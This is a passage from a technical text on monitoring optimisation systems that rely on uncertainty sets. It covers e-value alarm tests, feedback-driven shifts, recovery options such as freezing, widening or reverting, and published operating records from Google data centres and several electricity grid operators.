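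Daily checking can require more misses to raise an alarm than a single planned test. At the 5 per cent level, a single test needs 16 misses in 100 days, while it takes 19 for the score to be above 20 on day 100. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) shows that a limit of 20 can be stricter than necessary, partly because the score tends to jump past it. If the test has a fixed end date, the builder may be able to calculate a lower limit that still keeps false alarms to 5 per cent.

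The bet also determines which faults the test detects quickly. If the true miss rate is 20 per cent, the score takes about 67 days to reach 20. At 30 per cent it takes about 24 days, but at 15 per cent it takes more than two years. Betting on 15 per cent would shorten that last wait to about eight months. A builder who doesn't know which miss rate to expect can divide the initial stake among several bets and add up their scores, since a mixture of fair bets is also fair.

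A long quiet period makes the score slow to react. After 200 days with 20 misses, it has fallen to 0.00065, and it would then take 15 misses in a row to set off an alarm. One remedy is to start a new score at 1 every day and add up all the scores. Without a fault, this sum rises by at most 1 a day on average. *Reducing sequential change detection to sequential estimation* (2023) calls a process with such a limit an e-detector. If the alarm is set off when the sum reaches 1,000, the first false alarm comes after at least 1,000 days on average, and nine misses in a row always set it off.

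The count of misses can be misleading in two ways. A conformal set with an unlucky calibration sample may miss on 13 per cent of days instead of 10, and the 5 per cent limit on false alarms then no longer holds. Adaptive conformal inference steers the miss rate towards its target even when the data change, so the count may look normal after a change. The monitor should therefore also track the set's radius and broken constraints.

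Self-defeating predictions also distort the count. In the hospital example of Feng and colleagues, a follow-up appointment prevents a patient's return, so the model's correct warning is recorded as an error. This makes the model's warnings look less accurate than they are and its reassurances look more accurate. Assigning some follow-ups at random would remove this bias, but a hospital may have ethical reasons not to.

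### Signs, causes and responses

A rising miss rate doesn't identify the cause. The monitor can learn more from when the misses occur and which decisions they follow.

| Sign | Likely causes | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Empty intersection of sets | Changed source, dependent data or faulty records | Check the records, discard the intersection and start from a wide set |
| Misses that follow updates | The new policy has moved the outcomes | Return to a tested policy, then use a larger margin and smaller steps |
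| Misses concentrated in newly chosen decisions | Few data on these decisions, or selection of sets that look good by chance | Widen the sets for these decisions and calibrate them separately |
| Decisions that swing back and forth | Each update overreacts to the effect of the last | Freeze the policy, measure its effect and limit the size of changes |
| Outcomes no longer observed | Refused applicants, sold-out stock or unused roads | Try a random sample of the abandoned decisions |

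Suppose that the system in the example updated ten times in its 100 days, and that 12 of its 18 misses fell in the three days after an update. Those periods cover 30 of the 100 days. If the misses had nothing to do with the updates, the chance of 12 or more falling in those periods would be about 1 in 2,400. This would be strong evidence of a self-caused shift, unless the updates always fell on a day such as Monday, when misses might be more common anyway. Choosing the update days at random rules out that explanation.

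An empty intersection is a reliable alarm but can be slow. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows that the delay after a change grows with the square root of the length of the earlier record, so a record 100 times as long makes the delay about ten times as long. *Reducing sequential change detection to sequential estimation* starts a new sequence of sets at each observation, which avoids relying only on sets that contain all the old data. Howard and colleagues warn that a reset after an alarm can suddenly replace a very precise estimate with almost no information. The optimiser must be able to handle this change.

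Misses can also concentrate in new decisions because of how the optimiser chooses. If 20 roads each have a 5 per cent chance of a faulty set, one set is faulty on average. The optimiser is more likely to choose a road if a fault in its set makes the road look fast. A set that covers all the roads at once prevents this kind of error.

### Freezing, widening and returning

Freezing means keeping both the set and the policy as they are. It suits a system whose current decisions are still safe, because it gives the builder time to collect data under a single policy. It does not stop drift, and it keeps bad decisions in place as well as good ones. The airline in the earlier example could have stopped its spiral at a protection level of 30 by freezing, but its revenue would have stayed at 11,000 instead of 20,000.

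Widening the set protects against larger errors, but it also changes the decision, and with strong feedback the errors can grow faster than the set. It is safer to switch directly to a set that contains every physically possible outcome, if an acceptable decision exists for that set. Google uses a simple fallback of this kind. When a cluster is too full or has too little data for a forecast, the system sets the cluster's limit to its total machine capacity and therefore delays no jobs there. This and similar cases affect about 10 per cent of clusters on any day.

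After a system returns to an earlier policy, the data take time to return to what they were under that policy. Suppose the routing service has sent everyone down the road long enough for the average time to reach 45 minutes, then returns to a share of 0.1. If travel times again close a tenth of the gap each day, every trip falls outside the old set of 20.5 to 24.5 minutes for the first 16 days, and the slowest trips exceed the promised 34 minutes for the first eight. Conditions on the road may also have drifted in the meantime, and some drivers may have permanently changed their habits.

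When the system goes back to an earlier policy, it should start with a wide set and recalibrate before narrowing it. The builder also needs to keep a copy of each earlier policy and a record of when it worked and on what data. Jeong recommended that the California ISO consider going back to its previous method, which took percentiles of past forecast errors. He based this on a test of both methods on the same recent data, not on the old method's past performance.

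### Records of systems in operation

There is little published evidence from systems in operation. The examples below come from data centres and power grids, and most update a percentile or a reserve requirement instead of solving a formal robust optimisation problem.

Google's system is the most fully described. Every day, it forecasts how much capacity each cluster needs and adds the 97th percentile of the relative forecast errors from the last 90 days. It is meant to fall short of the flexible demand on no more than about one day a month. If demand comes close to the limit on two days in a row, the system can stop shifting that cluster's load for a week while the forecasts adapt. In two clusters that Radovanović and colleagues show in detail, the allowance for uncertainty put the average limit 18 and 33 per cent above the average load. They do not report how often clusters fell short.

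The two-day rule detects large faults quickly and moderate ones slowly. If bad days were independent and occurred at the permitted rate of 3 per cent, each cluster would have a false alarm about once every three years. If the rate rose to 50 per cent, the rule would take about six days to respond, but at 10 per cent it would take about 110. A betting test designed to detect a 10 per cent rate would take about 57 days. *Carbon-Aware Computing for Data Centers* (2024) proposes managing computing loads with distributionally robust optimisation, which would bring this application closer to the theory.

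ISO New England, the region's grid operator, describes its Do Not Exceed dispatch as a practical use of its research on adaptive robust optimisation. Each wind plant receives a new upper limit every five minutes and may produce any amount below it (ISO New England, 2015). ISO New England's *ISO-NE incorporates wind-powered resources into real-time dispatch with Do Not Exceed Dispatch* (2016) reports that the system went live on 25 May 2016, and gives expected benefits but no measured ones. Because the output of a plant under a limit doesn't show how much it could have produced, ISO New England (2016) requires such plants to report the output they would reach without the limit.

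The most detailed published measurements come from California. From February to September 2023, each 15-minute bound covered about 96 per cent of outcomes on its side, against a target of 97.5 per cent. Roughly 8 per cent of outcomes therefore fell outside the two bounds, compared with a target of 5 per cent. For the upper bound, the new method required 1,367 megawatts on average and covered 96 per cent of outcomes, while the older method required 1,510 megawatts and covered 97 per cent. In the evening peak, the new method required only 2 per cent less than the older one, and its average shortfall when the bound failed was 13 per cent larger.

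Coverage also varies between days, which the averages don't show. Motley (2023), who tested a related use of the method for the operator, found a large difference in coverage between the two methods on the days with the tightest supply. California ISO's *Briefing on mosaic quantile regression analysis* (2024) reports better coverage on weekdays than at weekends, and an improvement when the regression no longer separated weekdays from weekends. The operator kept the method, and Narasimhan (2025) still describes it in *2025 Q3 WEIM Resource Sufficiency Evaluation Report*.

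Other grid operators have published less about results. Elia (2020), the Belgian operator, says it already sizes some reserves dynamically. In Great Britain, NESO's *Dynamic Reserve Setting innovation project seeks to reduce balancing costs* describes a machine-learning tool that sets reserves a day ahead, and NESO says the tool is already recommending savings that the operator can safely make. ISO New England (2026) noted in March that American grid operators had not settled on a standard or best practice for securing enough flexibility under this kind of uncertainty.
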